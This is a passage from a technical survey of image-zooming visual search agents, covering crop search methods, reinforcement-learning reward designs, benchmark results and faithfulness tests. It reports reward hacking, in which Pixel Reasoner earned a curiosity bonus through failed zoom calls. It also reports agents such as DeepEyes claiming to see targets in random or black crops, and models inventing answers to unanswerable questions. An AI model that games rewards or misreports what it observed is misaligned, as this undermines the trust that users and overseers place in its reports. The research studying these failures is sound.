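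The gains were larger on 150 questions about satellite and aerial images, but they took more computation. The agent scored 45.1% with its own crops, 47.6% with basic FOVEA, and 54.7% with a version that plans one step ahead. For each candidate crop, this version has the model predict where it would zoom next, then scores those later views. This helps because a wide view may show where to zoom even when it is too blurry to answer from. Planning ahead used 9.5 times as many input tokens and 55 times as many output tokens as the plain agent.

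### Places the search never visits

Accuracy on the same aerial questions was 68.0% with human-marked crops. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to two kinds of search failure.

The first is a cold start, which happens when a target is invisible in the reduced image and the model gives its location almost no probability. The product *J* is close to zero however sharp a crop would be, so the search never goes there. In a test of 50 questions, the program got 25 wrong, and better scoring could not have helped because the right region was never among the candidates in any of those 25.

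Starting from nine proposed regions instead of one cut these misses from 25 to 7, but accuracy rose only from 50% to 54%. Finding the right region helps only if the model can use it, and in 13 of the 23 remaining errors the model received the right region and still answered wrong. *ViRA* (2026) reports a similar result for a trained agent. On images reduced to one megapixel, 78% of the agent's wrong answers came after a crop had covered the object.

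Objects that resemble the target cause the other failure. When asked to find the largest football field in an aerial image, the program used all its looks on smaller fields and never reached the largest.

In principle, a look in the wrong place should still make the next one better. Suppose the model gives the shop front a 60% chance of having the sign, and a crop there would reveal the sign 90% of the time if it were present. If the crop shows no sign, Bayes' rule lowers the chance to

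$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.1}{0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4} \approx 0.13$$

and the other places become more likely. Liu and colleagues found that a model does shift its estimates in this direction. After seeing a crop of an irrelevant area, it gave that area almost no probability and the true location more. But an irrelevant area is easy to rule out. A smaller football field is a real football field, and the model can reject it only by comparing it with the others.

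### How far to zoom

Each further zoom can lose the target. If a program cuts every crop from inside the previous one, a target that falls outside one crop is missing from all later ones. The chance of keeping the target through every step is therefore the product of the chances at each step. At 90% per step, three steps keep the target 73% of the time and five keep it 59%.

Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Zoom in, Click out*, measured how depth affects accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of high-resolution screenshots from professional software. The model clicks on the full screenshot, the program cuts out a window half as wide and half as high around the click, and the model clicks again. The program cuts each window from the original screenshot, so a window can extend beyond the previous one and include a target that was just outside it. The table shows accuracy in per cent,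 with depth 1 as the full screenshot.

| Model | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 54.0 | 67.2 | 68.9 | 69.1 |
| UI-Venus-7B | 50.3 | 60.9 | 63.9 | 64.1 |
| UI-Venus-72B | 61.4 | 70.5 | 72.1 | 72.7 |

The first zoom brings most of the gain, and the last adds at most 0.6 points. Halving the window twice worked better than cutting it to a quarter in one step (63.9% against 62.1%), probably because the second click can correct the first before the window gets small.

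The best minimum window size depends on the model. Qwen3-VL-32B improved from 65.2% with no minimum to 72.3% with a minimum of 1,024 pixels. UI-Venus-7B, which specialises in screens, did best at 384 pixels and lost 2.4 points at 1,024. Models also differ in which tasks they get wrong after zooming. On a group of easy tasks that UI-Venus-72B got right at first and wrong after zooming, Qwen3-VL-32B improved from 23.8% to 47.6% as it zoomed in.

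A better starting point also helps. Jiang and colleagues had the model click on the full screenshot and on each quarter of it separately. If a click in one quarter landed close to the full-screen click, they started from there. This raised Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy at depth 2 from 67.2% to 71.3%. When they instead marked all five clicks on one screenshot and asked the model to choose one, accuracy was only 61.9%. Liu and colleagues also found that the model chose less accurately when it saw all the options together. They divided aerial images into nine cells, and the model picked a cell centred on the right region 52% of the time when it judged each cell separately, but 34% when it saw all nine at once.

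Other methods set the size of the window from the model's uncertainty. *AutoFocus* (Yao, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) has the model propose several clicks and measures how unsure it is of each coordinate. If the model is less sure of the vertical position than the horizontal one, the search area becomes taller than it is wide. *UI-Zoomer* (2026) also zooms according to uncertainty, and reports a slightly larger gain on icons (12.5%) than on text (11.1%). Both methods would still have trouble when the model confidently clicks the wrong icon, because they would choose a narrow window in the wrong place or not zoom at all.

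Telling the model about its previous click lowered its accuracy. UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored 54.1% when each step started afresh, 51.0% when a red cross marked the earlier click, and 48% to 50% when the prompt described the click's position. With both the previous image and the previous click, accuracy fell to 19.0%. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to anchoring on earlier errors. Anchoring could explain the smaller drops, but a model that repeated its first clicks would score about as well as it did on the first look, so the extra image probably lowered accuracy in other ways too.

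## Visual search agents that state where to look

Visual search agents such as Mini-o3 choose where to look by writing coordinates as text, rather than relying on code that reads their attention weights.

The format of the coordinates depends on the model. In *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL writes pixel positions, Gemma 4 writes fractions between 0 and 1, and InternVL3.5 writes whole numbers from 0 to 1,000. For a sign in the middle of the earlier 4,000 × 3,000 pixel photo, InternVL3.5 might write 500, 500, 530 and 520 for the left, top, right and bottom edges. Rounding hardly matters, since one unit is at most 4 pixels. But if the model wrote 300 and 330 for the left and right edges, the crop would be 800 pixels too far left.

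General-purpose models are often poor at writing bounding boxes for small targets. When Ge and colleagues asked for boxes on severely shrunken images, Qwen2.5-VL gave none for 38% of V\* questions. InternVL3's boxes were large, typically 6% to 8% of the image, and rarely fitted the target.

Less is known about how often a written box disagrees with the same model's attention map. *LOCUS* (2026) measured how well a model's boxes matched the annotated region and how much of its attention fell inside that region, but did not compare the boxes with the attention directly. The closest evidence comes from the ConFoThinking tests, in which Qwen3-VL-8B's middle layers still favoured the right region on average when the model wrote a wrong box. A program that read those layers could presumably have found some of the regions the model failed to write down.

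### From guided search to tree search

Early systems left most of the search to a fixed procedure. In the system Wu and Xie published with V\* in 2023, the model named the missing objects in words, and a second model looked for them. ZoomEye treats the photo as a tree, with the whole photo as the root and smaller and smaller pieces as the branches. It runs the model on each piece to decide which branch to follow. *DeepEyes* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists V\* scores of 75.4% for Wu and Xie's system and 90.6% for ZoomEye.

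*Look Where It Matters* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents ZoomSearch, a method that adapts tree search to satellite and aerial images up to 20,000 pixels across and needs no training. ZoomSearch divides the image into a 3 × 3 grid, then divides the cells in the same way, so an image 9,000 pixels wide is split into cells 3,000, then 1,000, then 333 pixels wide.

Each cell gets two scores. An outside model rates how well the cell matches the question, and the model that answers the question rates whether the cell shows enough evidence. The outside model examines a large cell as a set of small tiles, so a single car can raise the cell's score even if it takes up very little of the cell. This should help with the cold starts that Liu and colleagues found.

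The program combines the scores into a number between 0 and 1. When it divides a cell, it keeps up to six parts that score above 0.6, or the best one if none does. It stops dividing a cell when the cell reaches the minimum size or maximum depth, or when its evidence score exceeds a threshold. The threshold starts at 1.0 and falls by 0.1 at each level, so the search accepts weaker evidence as it goes deeper. The program then places the selected cells on a new, smaller image that preserves their rough positions, and the model answers from that image.

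ZoomSearch raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy by 26.3% of its original value on LRS-VQA, a set of questions about very large satellite and aerial images, and more than doubled it on MME-RealWorld's questions about such images. It also needed 20% to 44% less computation than earlier search methods.

The rules suggest several ways the search could fail. The program doesn't go back to a cell it has dropped, so one low score can remove the target for good. In an area with nothing relevant, it still keeps the highest-scoring cell, which is likely to contain something that resembles the target. The model that gives the answer also produces the evidence score, so it could settle on a smaller football field when the question asks for the largest.

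### Learning to zoom by trial and error

In April 2025 OpenAI released o3, a model that could zoom in on images while reasoning. OpenAI did not explain how it trained the model to do this, and other researchers tried to reproduce the behaviour with reinforcement learning. A typical round of training has five steps.

1. The model receives an image and a question, and writes some reasoning.
2. It then writes either an answer or a box. If it writes a box, a program adds the crop to the conversation and the model continues reasoning.
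3. Once the model answers, a grader compares the answer with the correct one and gives a reward, such as 1 for right and 0 for wrong.
4. The model tries the same question several more times. DeepEyes and Mini-o3 both use 16 attempts. The model picks its words partly at random, so the attempts use different boxes.
5. The training program makes the text of the better attempts more likely and the text of the worse ones less likely.

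For the last step, these projects calculate an advantage for each attempt *i* from its reward *r*ᵢ:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

The mean and standard deviation cover all the attempts at that question. If one attempt out of four is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the advantages are about 1.73 for the right attempt and −0.58 for each of the others. If every attempt fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

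The advantage applies to everything the model wrote in an attempt, including its boxes, so no one has to mark the correct region. But a useless crop also becomes more likely if the attempt happened to end in the right answer.

### Three ways to keep a model zooming

Early in training, zooming tends to lower a model's reward, because the boxes it chooses often miss the relevant part of the image. Reinforcement learning can then teach the model to stop zooming before it has learned to zoom well. DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner and Mini-o3 all started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and dealt with this problem in different ways.

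DeepEyes learned without worked demonstrations. For its questions about small details, Zheng and colleagues kept only those that the model could answer when given the correct region. They also added a bonus to the reward:

$$R = R_{\text{acc}} + R_{\text{format}} + \mathbb{1}[R_{\text{acc}} > 0]\,R_{\text{tool}}$$

The first two terms reward a right answer and well-formed text. The bonus, *R*_tool, counts only if the answer is right and the model zoomed at least once. Without a bonus, the model soon stopped zooming and scored 55.4% on HR-Bench's 8K images. It scored 71.8% with a bonus for every attempt that included a zoom, right or wrong, and 72.6% with the conditional bonus.

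Over about the first 20 training steps, DeepEyes zoomed in more and more often but placed its boxes poorly. From then until about step 45, it still zoomed in often, and its boxes improved. After that, it zoomed in less often without losing accuracy. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, training raised the model's score from 71.2% to 90.1% on V\* and from 65.3% to 72.6% on HR-Bench 8K.

However, most of the gain on V\* doesn't depend on zooming. Zheng and colleagues also trained the same model on the same questions with text reasoning alone. This text-only version scored 88.5% on V\* and 75.4% on HR-Bench's 4K images, compared with 90.1% and 75.1% for DeepEyes. DeepEyes was clearly ahead only on the 8K images, at 72.6% against 60.8%, and more than a third of that gap arose because text-only training lowered the original model's score.

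*Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) repeated the DeepEyes training and tested the model with and without its zoom tool. The tool raised accuracy from 83.3% to 85.5% on V\* and from 68.9% to 69.9% on the 8K images, but lowered it from 73.5% to 71.5% on the 4K images. The training seems to have made the model better at reading the full image, which Wei and colleagues' single-pass distillation was designed to do.

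Su, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel Reasoner*, call the tendency to give up on zooming a "learning trap". They first trained the model on 7,500 worked examples, 5,500 of which used a visual operation such as zooming into an image or picking out a video frame. Some examples included a deliberately wrong look followed by the right one. They didn't train the model to produce the text of the wrong look, so that it would learn to recover from the mistake without learning to make it. Even after this training, the share of attempts with a visual operation fell from about 55% to zero within 240 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning.

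Su and colleagues therefore added a curiosity reward and a penalty for overuse:

$$r' = r + \alpha \max(H - \rho,\, 0)\, z + \beta \min(N - n,\, 0)$$

Here *r* is the reward for a right answer, *ρ* is the share of attempts at the question that used a visual operation, and *H* is the lowest share the researchers want. *z* is 1 if this attempt used an operation and 0 otherwise, *n* is the number of operations it used, and *N* is the limit on that number. The weights *α* and *β* scale the two added terms. If *H* is 0.5 and two of eight attempts zoom, each of those two gets a bonus of 0.25*α*. The bonus disappears once four of the eight zoom. With a limit of three, an attempt that uses five operations loses 2*β*.

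Pixel Reasoner scored 84.3% on V\*, compared with 81.1% when trained without the curiosity reward and 70.4% for the original model. The reward's 3.2-point gain on V\* is only six questions, but the reward also raised the InfoVQA score from 80.7 to 84.0.

Unlike DeepEyes' bonus, the curiosity bonus also goes to attempts with wrong answers, and a model can exploit it. When Su and colleagues left out the examples of recovery, the model collected the bonus without learning to look. It issued zoom commands that failed, ignored the error messages and answered from its text reasoning.

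Mini-o3 addresses a different reason for short searches. An attempt that runs out of turns has no answer, so ordinary training gives it no reward and makes long searches less likely. At the start of Mini-o3's training, more than 20% of attempts ended this way. Lai and colleagues multiply each advantage by *M*ᵢ, which is 1 if the attempt finished within the limits on turns and text length and 0 if it did not:

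$$A'_i = M_i A_i$$

When unfinished searches counted neither for nor against the model in training, its accuracy on hard VisualProbe questions rose from 32.2% to 44.4%. The average number of turns in successful VisualProbe searches rose from 3.0 to 5.5. Lai and colleagues allowed only six turns in training, but accuracy kept rising when they let the trained model use up to 32.

Mini-o3 needed demonstrations to learn from. Lai and colleagues wrote six by hand and had another model imitate them until they had about 6,000 that ended in a correct answer. Without training on these demonstrations, Mini-o3 averaged one turn and scored 25.4% on the hard questions.

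Lai and colleagues tested all three agents themselves. The table shows their results as accuracy in per cent.

| Model | V\* | HR-Bench 8K | VisualProbe, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.5 | 62.7 | 23.9 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 86.3 | 66.9 | 28.8 |
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 69.5 | 35.1 |
| Mini-o3 | 88.2 | 73.3 | 48.0 |

The differences are largest on VisualProbe, where a model usually has to try several places. Mini-o3 had an advantage there because it trained on 4,000 questions from the same collection. In a separate test, leaving those questions out of its training lowered its score on the hard set by 8.6 points. DeepEyes rarely searches for long, averaging only about one zoom per question on HR-Bench 4K.

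A later project, InSight-o3, gives the search to a separate agent. According to *InSight-doc* (2026), this agent can also find regions that a question describes only vaguely. Another later project, *ZoomLynx* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2026), also trains the model to decide when to stop.

### Zooming in commercial models

OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) describes how o3 and o4-mini cropped, enlarged and rotated a user's image as part of their reasoning. OpenAI reported 95.7% on V\* and considered the benchmark largely solved. It also listed three weaknesses. The models sometimes made redundant tool calls, and they could take different routes on repeated attempts at a problem, some of which led to wrong answers. They could also misread an image after using their tools correctly, which is a failure of premise 4. OpenAI has since removed both models from ChatGPT and deprecated them for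 developers.

In Google's version, Agentic Vision, the model writes code instead of specifying a box. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind gives Gemini 3 Flash the ability to actively explore images*, Gemini 3 Flash plans what to do, then writes and runs Python code that crops, rotates or draws on the image. The result goes back into the model's context before it answers. The model can also use code to mark objects one by one as it counts them. At launch, some of these features didn't yet work automatically.

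Anthropic's instructions for developers adding a zoom tool, *Giving Claude a Zoom Tool for Reading Fine Image Detail* (Yasser and Abrams, 2025), explain that Claude sees an image once, at a fixed effective resolution, and that no prompt can recover a chart label that is too small at that resolution. With the tool, Claude can request a region and receive an enlarged crop.

Anthropic's toolsets for operating computers and browsers also use zoom images. According to Anthropic's *Vision* guide, the API shrinks ordinary images that exceed the model's limits but rejects oversized zoom images from these toolsets, so the developer's program has to fit the crop to the limits before returning it.

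### Why tools helped Sonnet 5 and not GPT-6-luna

Sarch and colleagues tested two recent commercial models with and without tools. Besides VisualProbe, they used PinpointBench and O3-Bench. PinpointBench has tiny targets in very large images, and its questions don't hint at the location. O3-Bench has maps and charts with evidence in several places. The scores are percentages.

| Questions | Sonnet 5, no tools | Sonnet 5, native tools | Sonnet 5, zoom tool | GPT-6-luna, no tools | GPT-6-luna, tools |
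|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualProbe, easy | 53.9 | 58.2 | 72.3 | 67.4 | 61.0 |
| VisualProbe, medium | 34.3 | 47.4 | 64.9 | 48.9 | 52.6 |
| VisualProbe, hard | 26.4 | 29.2 | 60.4 | 48.1 | 47.2 |
| VisualProbe, all | 38.1 | 46.6 | 66.0 | 53.8 | 53.8 |
| PinpointBench | 34.4 | 49.4 | 61.4 | 54.3 | 55.0 |
| O3-Bench | 64.1 | 73.6 | 84.9 | 75.7 | 79.4 |

The zoom tool raised Sonnet 5's score on VisualProbe by 28 points, while GPT-6-luna scored 53.8% with and without tools. One possible reason is that the models had different tools. With its native tools, Sonnet 5 gained only 8.5 points overall and answered only three more of the 106 hard questions correctly. If GPT-6-luna was also using its native tools, the gains to compare are 8.5 points and zero, and much of the contrast comes from the quality of the zoom tool.

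The models may also have started with different amounts of detail. Images for the hard VisualProbe questions average nearly 20 million pixels. Claude's limit of 4,784 image tokens corresponds to about 3.75 million pixels, so Sonnet 5 at first received at most a fifth of the original pixels. When the original file is available, the zoom tool crops from it and could restore the missing detail.

OpenAI's default settings for GPT-6 Astra would keep such an image at full size. Sarch and colleagues' standard settings cap images at 10 million pixels, so if GPT-6-luna handles images as Astra does, it still got about half the pixels. This would fit its much higher score without tools. But it can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-6-luna still answered nearly half the questions wrong, and Ge and colleagues found that crops often correct errors without adding new pixels.

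A detailed first view may also lead a model to zoom less. When Lai and colleagues raised Mini-o3's image limit from 2 million to 12 million pixels, the average number of turns fell from 6.5 to 1.0, and accuracy on the hard questions fell from 48.0% to 36.1%. They attribute this to the model stopping too early. GPT-6-luna could have the same problem, though Mini-o3 is a much smaller model with different training. Counting how often GPT-6-luna used its tools would help show whether it does.

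GPT-6-luna's total was the same with and without tools, but the percentages imply that with them it got ten more medium questions right, nine fewer easy ones and one fewer hard one. The tools may have corrected some answers and spoiled about as many others, which the earlier formula for the value of a second look allows. Changes this small could also be chance. On O3-Bench, GPT-6-luna gained 3.7 points with tools, so they may help it more when the evidence is in several places.

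Sonnet 5's lower starting resolution and the better tool probably explain most of the contrast. Sarch and colleagues' results for open models show that skill with the tool matters too. With tools, Qwen3.5-9B gained 8.9 points on VisualProbe but lost 6.8 on V\*. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 51.7% on VisualProbe with a zoom tool before any special training, and 62.7% after ordinary reinforcement learning with the same tool. It reached 70.3%, more than Sonnet 5 with the zoom tool, when trained with Persistent Exploration, a method that makes the model continue searching after a wrong answer.

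## Noticing a wrong first look and recovering from it

Premise 4 requires the model to notice when a crop doesn't show the target, look somewhere else, and then answer from the crop that does show it. Final scores can't show which of these steps the model completed, because it can ignore a useless crop and still answer correctly from the original photo.

### Right answers without the right crop

Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeV*, measured how often this happens on V\*. For each question an agent answered correctly, they showed GPT-4o the question and the agent's crops. They counted the search as faithful if GPT-4o judged that any crop contained an object the question asked about. By this measure, 57% of DeepEyes' right answers and 43% of Pixel Reasoner's came from faithful searches, and the agents gave the rest without cropping the target.

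These need not be lucky guesses, because the original photo stays in the context and DeepEyes can answer most V\* questions without zooming. The measure also favours agents that make many crops, because one good crop is enough. More importantly, it checks only what the crops contain, so an agent could crop the target, ignore the crop and still count as faithful.

Hou and colleagues then trained their own agent, CodeV, which crops images by writing Python code. Its reward has one part for the answer and one for the crops:

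$$R = \lambda_{\text{acc}}\, r_{\text{acc}} + \lambda_{\text{tool}}\, r_{\text{tool}}$$

For *r*_tool, a judge model sees the question and each crop, but not CodeV's reasoning, and scores whether the crop gives useful evidence. The program averages these scores over the search. The two weights λ set the balance between the parts of the reward. Hou and colleagues report that this reward made CodeV's searches much more faithful without lowering its accuracy. But the reward doesn't depend on what CodeV writes about a crop after receiving it, which turned out to be a weakness.

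### What agents report seeing

*Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* tests whether agents notice a wrong first look by changing what the zoom tool returns. When each agent working on V\* asked for its first crop, the researchers gave it a crop centred on the target, a random crop without the target, or a plain grey or black image. A judge model then recorded whether the agent reported seeing the target in its next response.

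The table gives results in per cent. FaithTWI is the researchers' own agent, and the last column covers equal numbers of target and random crops.

| Agent | Says the target is missing from a crop that shows it | Reports the target in a random crop | Reports the target in a black image | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6 | 98.8 | 98.0 | 50.0 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 2.3 | 56.9 | 95.1 | 70.8 |
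| CodeV | 87.9 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 55.2 |
| FaithTWI | 8.7 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 94.5 |

DeepEyes almost always reported that the target was present, whatever image it received, so it scored no better than a program that always outputs "yes". Pixel Reasoner did worse with black images than with random crops, perhaps because a black image contains nothing that contradicts the model's prediction.

CodeV had the opposite bias and usually wrote that the target wasn't there. In one example, it cropped the right area but didn't recognise the target, then zoomed in several more times and answered correctly. Rewarding an agent for good crops evidently doesn't teach it to recognise a good crop.

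Four people also labelled what the agents did after cropping the wrong region. In 91% of cases, DeepEyes continued as if the crop showed the target, and it never zoomed again. Pixel Reasoner continued as if the target were there in 85% of cases and zoomed again in 6%. FaithTWI zoomed again in 92% of cases and CodeV in 76%, but CodeV also zooms again after crops that do show the target, so its retries are not evidence that it had checked the crop.

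### Answers that come before the crop

DeepEyes may ignore its crops because it has usually answered before it zooms in. On 88% of V\* questions, its first turn stated or clearly implied an answer before it called the zoom tool, and 95% of those answers did not change. Asked for the colour of a cart, DeepEyes wrote that the cart was green, chose that option, and only then zoomed in. Pixel Reasoner and CodeV answered early on only 22% and 8% of questions, so their errors must have other causes.

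DeepEyes also gives its first crop only 0.7% of its attention while writing the next response, averaged over all layers and heads. The figure is 1.1% for CodeV, 6.0% for Pixel Reasoner and 7.7% for FaithTWI. Attention to the crop is not enough to catch a mistake, because Pixel Reasoner gives it nearly as much as FaithTWI does and still misses most of its own mistakes.

In an example from *ViRA*, researchers edited a street photo to replace the smartphone a woman was holding up with a TV remote. DeepEyes cropped the whole remote but wrote that the enlarged image confirmed a smartphone. Given only the same crop in a new conversation, it answered "TV remote". The model could therefore read the crop, but something in the earlier context, probably its expectation of a smartphone, overrode what the crop showed. This is a clear case of entrenchment, although the first look was in the right place.

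Reinforcement learning can create this habit. FaithTWI repeated DeepEyes' training and tested the model every ten steps. At first, the model reported the target in 52% of random crops, and by the end in all of them. Meanwhile, its V\* accuracy without tools rose from 71.9% to 83.3%. As the model learned to answer more questions from the whole photo, it needed its crops less, but without reading them it could still earn DeepEyes' bonus for zooming.

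### Training on questions that need the crop

The researchers concluded that an agent should train on questions where the crop makes a difference. Before using a question *q* about an image *I*, they test the current model with and without the correct crop *V*⁺, and keep the question if

$$\mathrm{acc}(I, V^{+}, q) - \mathrm{acc}(I, q) \ge \delta$$

If the model answers correctly in two of eight attempts from the image alone and in six of eight with the crop, the difference is 0.5. The test uses the current version of the model throughout training, so it rejects a question once the model can answer without the crop. Only 23% of the questions passed. FaithTWI also gets a small bonus for answering without the tool when it can do so reliably, and it practises on questions whose evidence the researchers have hidden, where the correct response is that the answer can't be determined.

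On HR-Bench's 8K images, the trained agent scored 77.3% with its zoom tool and 71.5% without it, so at least some of its answers depend on its crops. In the same researchers' tests, the released versions of DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner and CodeV gained at most three points from their tools on V\* or HR-Bench, and DeepEyes lost two points on V\*.

FaithTWI learned to notice a bad crop from the 1,000 worked examples it studied before reinforcement learning, rather than from the choice of questions. Some of these examples showed a first zoom that missed, a remark that the target wasn't in the crop, and a second zoom to the right place. When the researchers left out these examples, the model reported the target in 96% of random crops. When they kept the examples but dropped both the selection of questions and the bonus, it did so in only 7%. The selection and the bonus contributed more to accuracy,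 and together raised the HR-Bench 8K score from 71.9% to 77.3%.

### Recovering from a forced bad crop

Noticing a bad crop is useful only if the next one is better. In their work on ZoomLynx, Wei and colleagues tested whether models could recover from a bad first crop, using 150 questions from ZoomBench and 150 from their own benchmark, Aperture-580. For each question, they gave every model the same first crop, which covered less than a fifth of the evidence region, and let the model choose its next crops, up to a total of three.

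The base model, Qwen3-VL-4B, looked again on 82.7% of the ZoomBench questions. It made a later crop that covered at least half of the evidence on 52.7%, and it made such a crop and also answered correctly on 28.7%. The corresponding figures for Aperture were 95.3%, 70.0% and 40.7%.

ZoomLynx is the same model after training on its own mistakes. When one of the model's crops missed the target, Wei and colleagues kept the failed request and the image it returned, then used a much larger model to continue the search from there. ZoomLynx learned from the corrected continuation. The full training set has about 237,000 examples and also includes questions that need no zoom, one zoom, several zooms, or a refusal to answer. The table groups the 150 questions in each set by how far the model got, as percentages.

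| Questions | Model | Didn't look again | Looked again but missed the evidence | Found it, answered wrong | Found it, answered right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZoomBench | Base | 17.3 | 30.0 | 24.0 | 28.7 |
| ZoomBench | ZoomLynx | 3.3 | 40.0 | 20.7 | 36.0 |
| Aperture-580 | Base | 4.7 | 25.3 | 29.3 | 40.7 |
| Aperture-580 | ZoomLynx | 0.7 | 10.0 | 33.3 | 56.0 |

Not looking again was the least common failure, even before training. On ZoomBench, training turned most of those cases into second looks, but many of those second looks also missed. This is partly because the benchmark's marked regions include some of the surroundings, so a tight crop of the object can cover less than half of a region. On Aperture-580, training made the model much better at finding the evidence. But on both benchmarks, ZoomLynx still gave wrong answers to more than a third of the questions where it had found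 the evidence.

In one Aperture example, the forced crop shows the side of an entrance without the door number. The base model keeps cropping nearby and misreads the number. A version of ZoomLynx with further training goes back to the entrance wall, centres its crop on the number plate and reads 26.

The last column of the table understates the models' accuracy because it leaves out correct answers to questions where no later crop covered half of the evidence. When all correct answers are counted, the base model scored 49.3% on the ZoomBench questions after the bad crop and 48.7% without it, so the bad crop did no overall harm. On the Aperture questions, it scored 48.0% after the bad crop and 57.3% without it, or 14 fewer correct answers out of 150. ZoomLynx's score did not drop on either set.

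A model can probably recover more easily from a forced crop than from its own mistake. If someone else chose a crop that shows only water, a model that already had a good estimate of the bridge's location can look there next. But a model that chose the wrong place itself has to discard the estimate that led it there.

FaithTWI's behaviour supports this. It ended by declaring the question unanswerable in 48.5% of cases where its own crop missed the target, but in only 4% of cases where a random crop replaced its own. Every question in V\* has an answer. Its own crops missed only a few dozen times, presumably on harder photos, but the gap is large, so a recovery rate from forced crops is best read as an upper estimate.

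### Unnecessary looks and unanswerable questions

An agent that always looks again would do well in a recovery test but waste many looks on other questions. Aperture-580 therefore includes questions that a model can answer from the whole image. The base model zoomed in for 75% of these, and ZoomLynx for 28%. On questions that do need a closer look, ZoomLynx zoomed in slightly more often than the base model (87% against 83%), so it had partly learned to tell the two kinds apart.

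Another 74 questions cannot be answered from the image, because the target is too small or too blurred even in a sharp crop. The base model declined to answer 52 of them. ZoomLynx declined 59 and made up answers to the other 15.

Wei and colleagues also gave ZoomLynx a further round of reinforcement learning, with a penalty for each zoom and no examples of unanswerable questions. The resulting model zoomed in unnecessarily on only 20% of the easy questions. But it also made up answers to 30 of the 74 unanswerable ones, and zoomed in less often when it needed to. Wei and colleagues suggest that the missing examples were a cause. The penalty may also have contributed, since it discouraged the model from looking again but not from guessing confidently.

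### Training a model to try again

Stopping too early is a much more common problem when agents choose their own crops on harder questions. Sarch and colleagues had GPT-6.1 sort the failures of two models on VisualProbe into four kinds. Giving up or answering too soon accounted for 75.1% of Qwen3-VL-8B's failures and 85.4% of Gemma 4's. A person who checked 50 of these labels agreed with 96% of them.

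Forcing a model to keep looking can correct a wrong first look, but it also extends searches that have already found the right answer, giving the model a chance to replace it with a wrong one. Sarch and colleagues took a version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and forced it to keep zooming until it reached the turn limit. Its overall accuracy was 62.3%, compared with 62.7% when it could stop by itself. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 52.8% on the hard questions but fell from 73.8% to 68.8% on the easy ones.

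Persistent Exploration, their training method, continues only the searches that end in a wrong answer. It works as follows.

1. The model searches and gives an answer, which the program compares with the known right answer.
2. If the answer is wrong, the program deletes it along with the reasoning that led to it, but keeps the earlier reasoning and crops.
3. The program starts the model's next turn with a fixed text, which says that the evidence isn't decisive yet and that a different region needs inspecting. It then forces another zoom.
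4. This repeats until the model answers correctly or reaches its limit.

Between 18% and 29% of initially failed attempts reached the right answer this way. This also gave the model more to learn from, since for Qwen3-VL-8B the share of questions on which every attempt failed fell from 38% to 23%.

The training then combines three terms:

$$L = L_{\text{search}} + \beta L_{\text{wrong}} + \lambda L_{\text{judge}}$$

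The first applies reinforcement learning to the full search, including any recovery. The second applies it to all the deleted wrong answers, which usually makes those answers less likely. In the third, the model receives one of its own answers and learns to predict whether to accept it or try again.

The method needs this third term because the right answer isn't known at test time. After each answer, the program prompts the model to accept it or retry, and forces another zoom if the model gives "retry" a probability above one half. In training, every retry follows a wrong answer. At test time, the model may reject a right answer or accept a wrong one, so the method again depends on premise 3. The model also hasn't been trained on retries that follow a right answer, so it might abandon that answer too readily.

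The judgement seems good enough to help. Persistent Exploration scored 66.0% on the hard questions, compared with 50.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning, and leaving out the third term lowered its overall score from 70.3% to 66.6%. Its overall lead over ordinary reinforcement learning grew from 1.9 points with a limit of two zooms to 7.6 points with a limit of ten.

Part of the gain comes from spending more attempts on difficult questions. A method called Never Give Up, which restarts failed questions from scratch during training, reached 68.0% overall. Persistent Exploration scored slightly lower than that when either its second or its third term was removed, but it kept a clear lead on the hard questions, where Never Give Up scored 59.4%. The record of earlier looks therefore seems to help most when there are many places to search.

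This may seem to conflict with the findings that UI-TARS clicked less accurately when shown its previous click and that Mini-o3 answered better after researchers deleted its mistaken looks. The difference may be that Persistent Exploration deletes the wrong answer but keeps the crops the model viewed before reaching it. The crops show where the model has already looked, while a wrong answer left in the context might lead it back to the same place. Sarch and colleagues also train the model on these longer searches, so it has practice using the earlier crops.

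### What persistence costs

Sarch and colleagues then had Gemini 3.1 Pro read every search on the VisualProbe test and mark the behaviours that occurred. Some results for Qwen3-VL-8B follow, as percentages of all searches.

| Behaviour | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Persistent Exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises a failed crop or a contradiction | 6.2 | 5.7 | 64.9 |
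| Changes its plan and gets useful evidence | 2.5 | 5.1 | 49.1 |
| Stops too early | 29.2 | 23.8 | 9.7 |
| Returns to the same region for no new information | 5.1 | 1.9 | 63.2 |
| Repeats an action that has failed | 3.7 | 1.6 | 45.2 |

In one search, the model had to read the second row of numbers on the right side of a blue shipping container. It first read 742407 from labels on the left, then moved to the right side and found the correct number, 742077. The two numbers are so similar that a model could easily have stopped at the first.

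The increases in the table are somewhat misleading, because a longer search gives every behaviour, good or bad, more chances to occur. Still, nearly two-thirds of the searches now include a pointless return to a region the model has already seen. Ordinary reinforcement learning had made such returns rarer. Sarch and colleagues already penalise repeated crops in training, and they say the next step is to make the model more selective about when it keeps searching.

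### Finding the right region and still answering wrongly

In the remaining kind of failure, the model finds the evidence and still gets the answer wrong. *ViRA* measures this with sets of three versions of the same photo that differ only in one tiny object. In the street photo, the woman holds up a smartphone, a calculator or a TV remote. A model that always answers "smartphone" is right on one version in three but never solves a whole set. The table gives results in per cent for 762 sets, with every image and crop limited to one megapixel.

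| Model | Versions answered correctly | Whole sets answered correctly |
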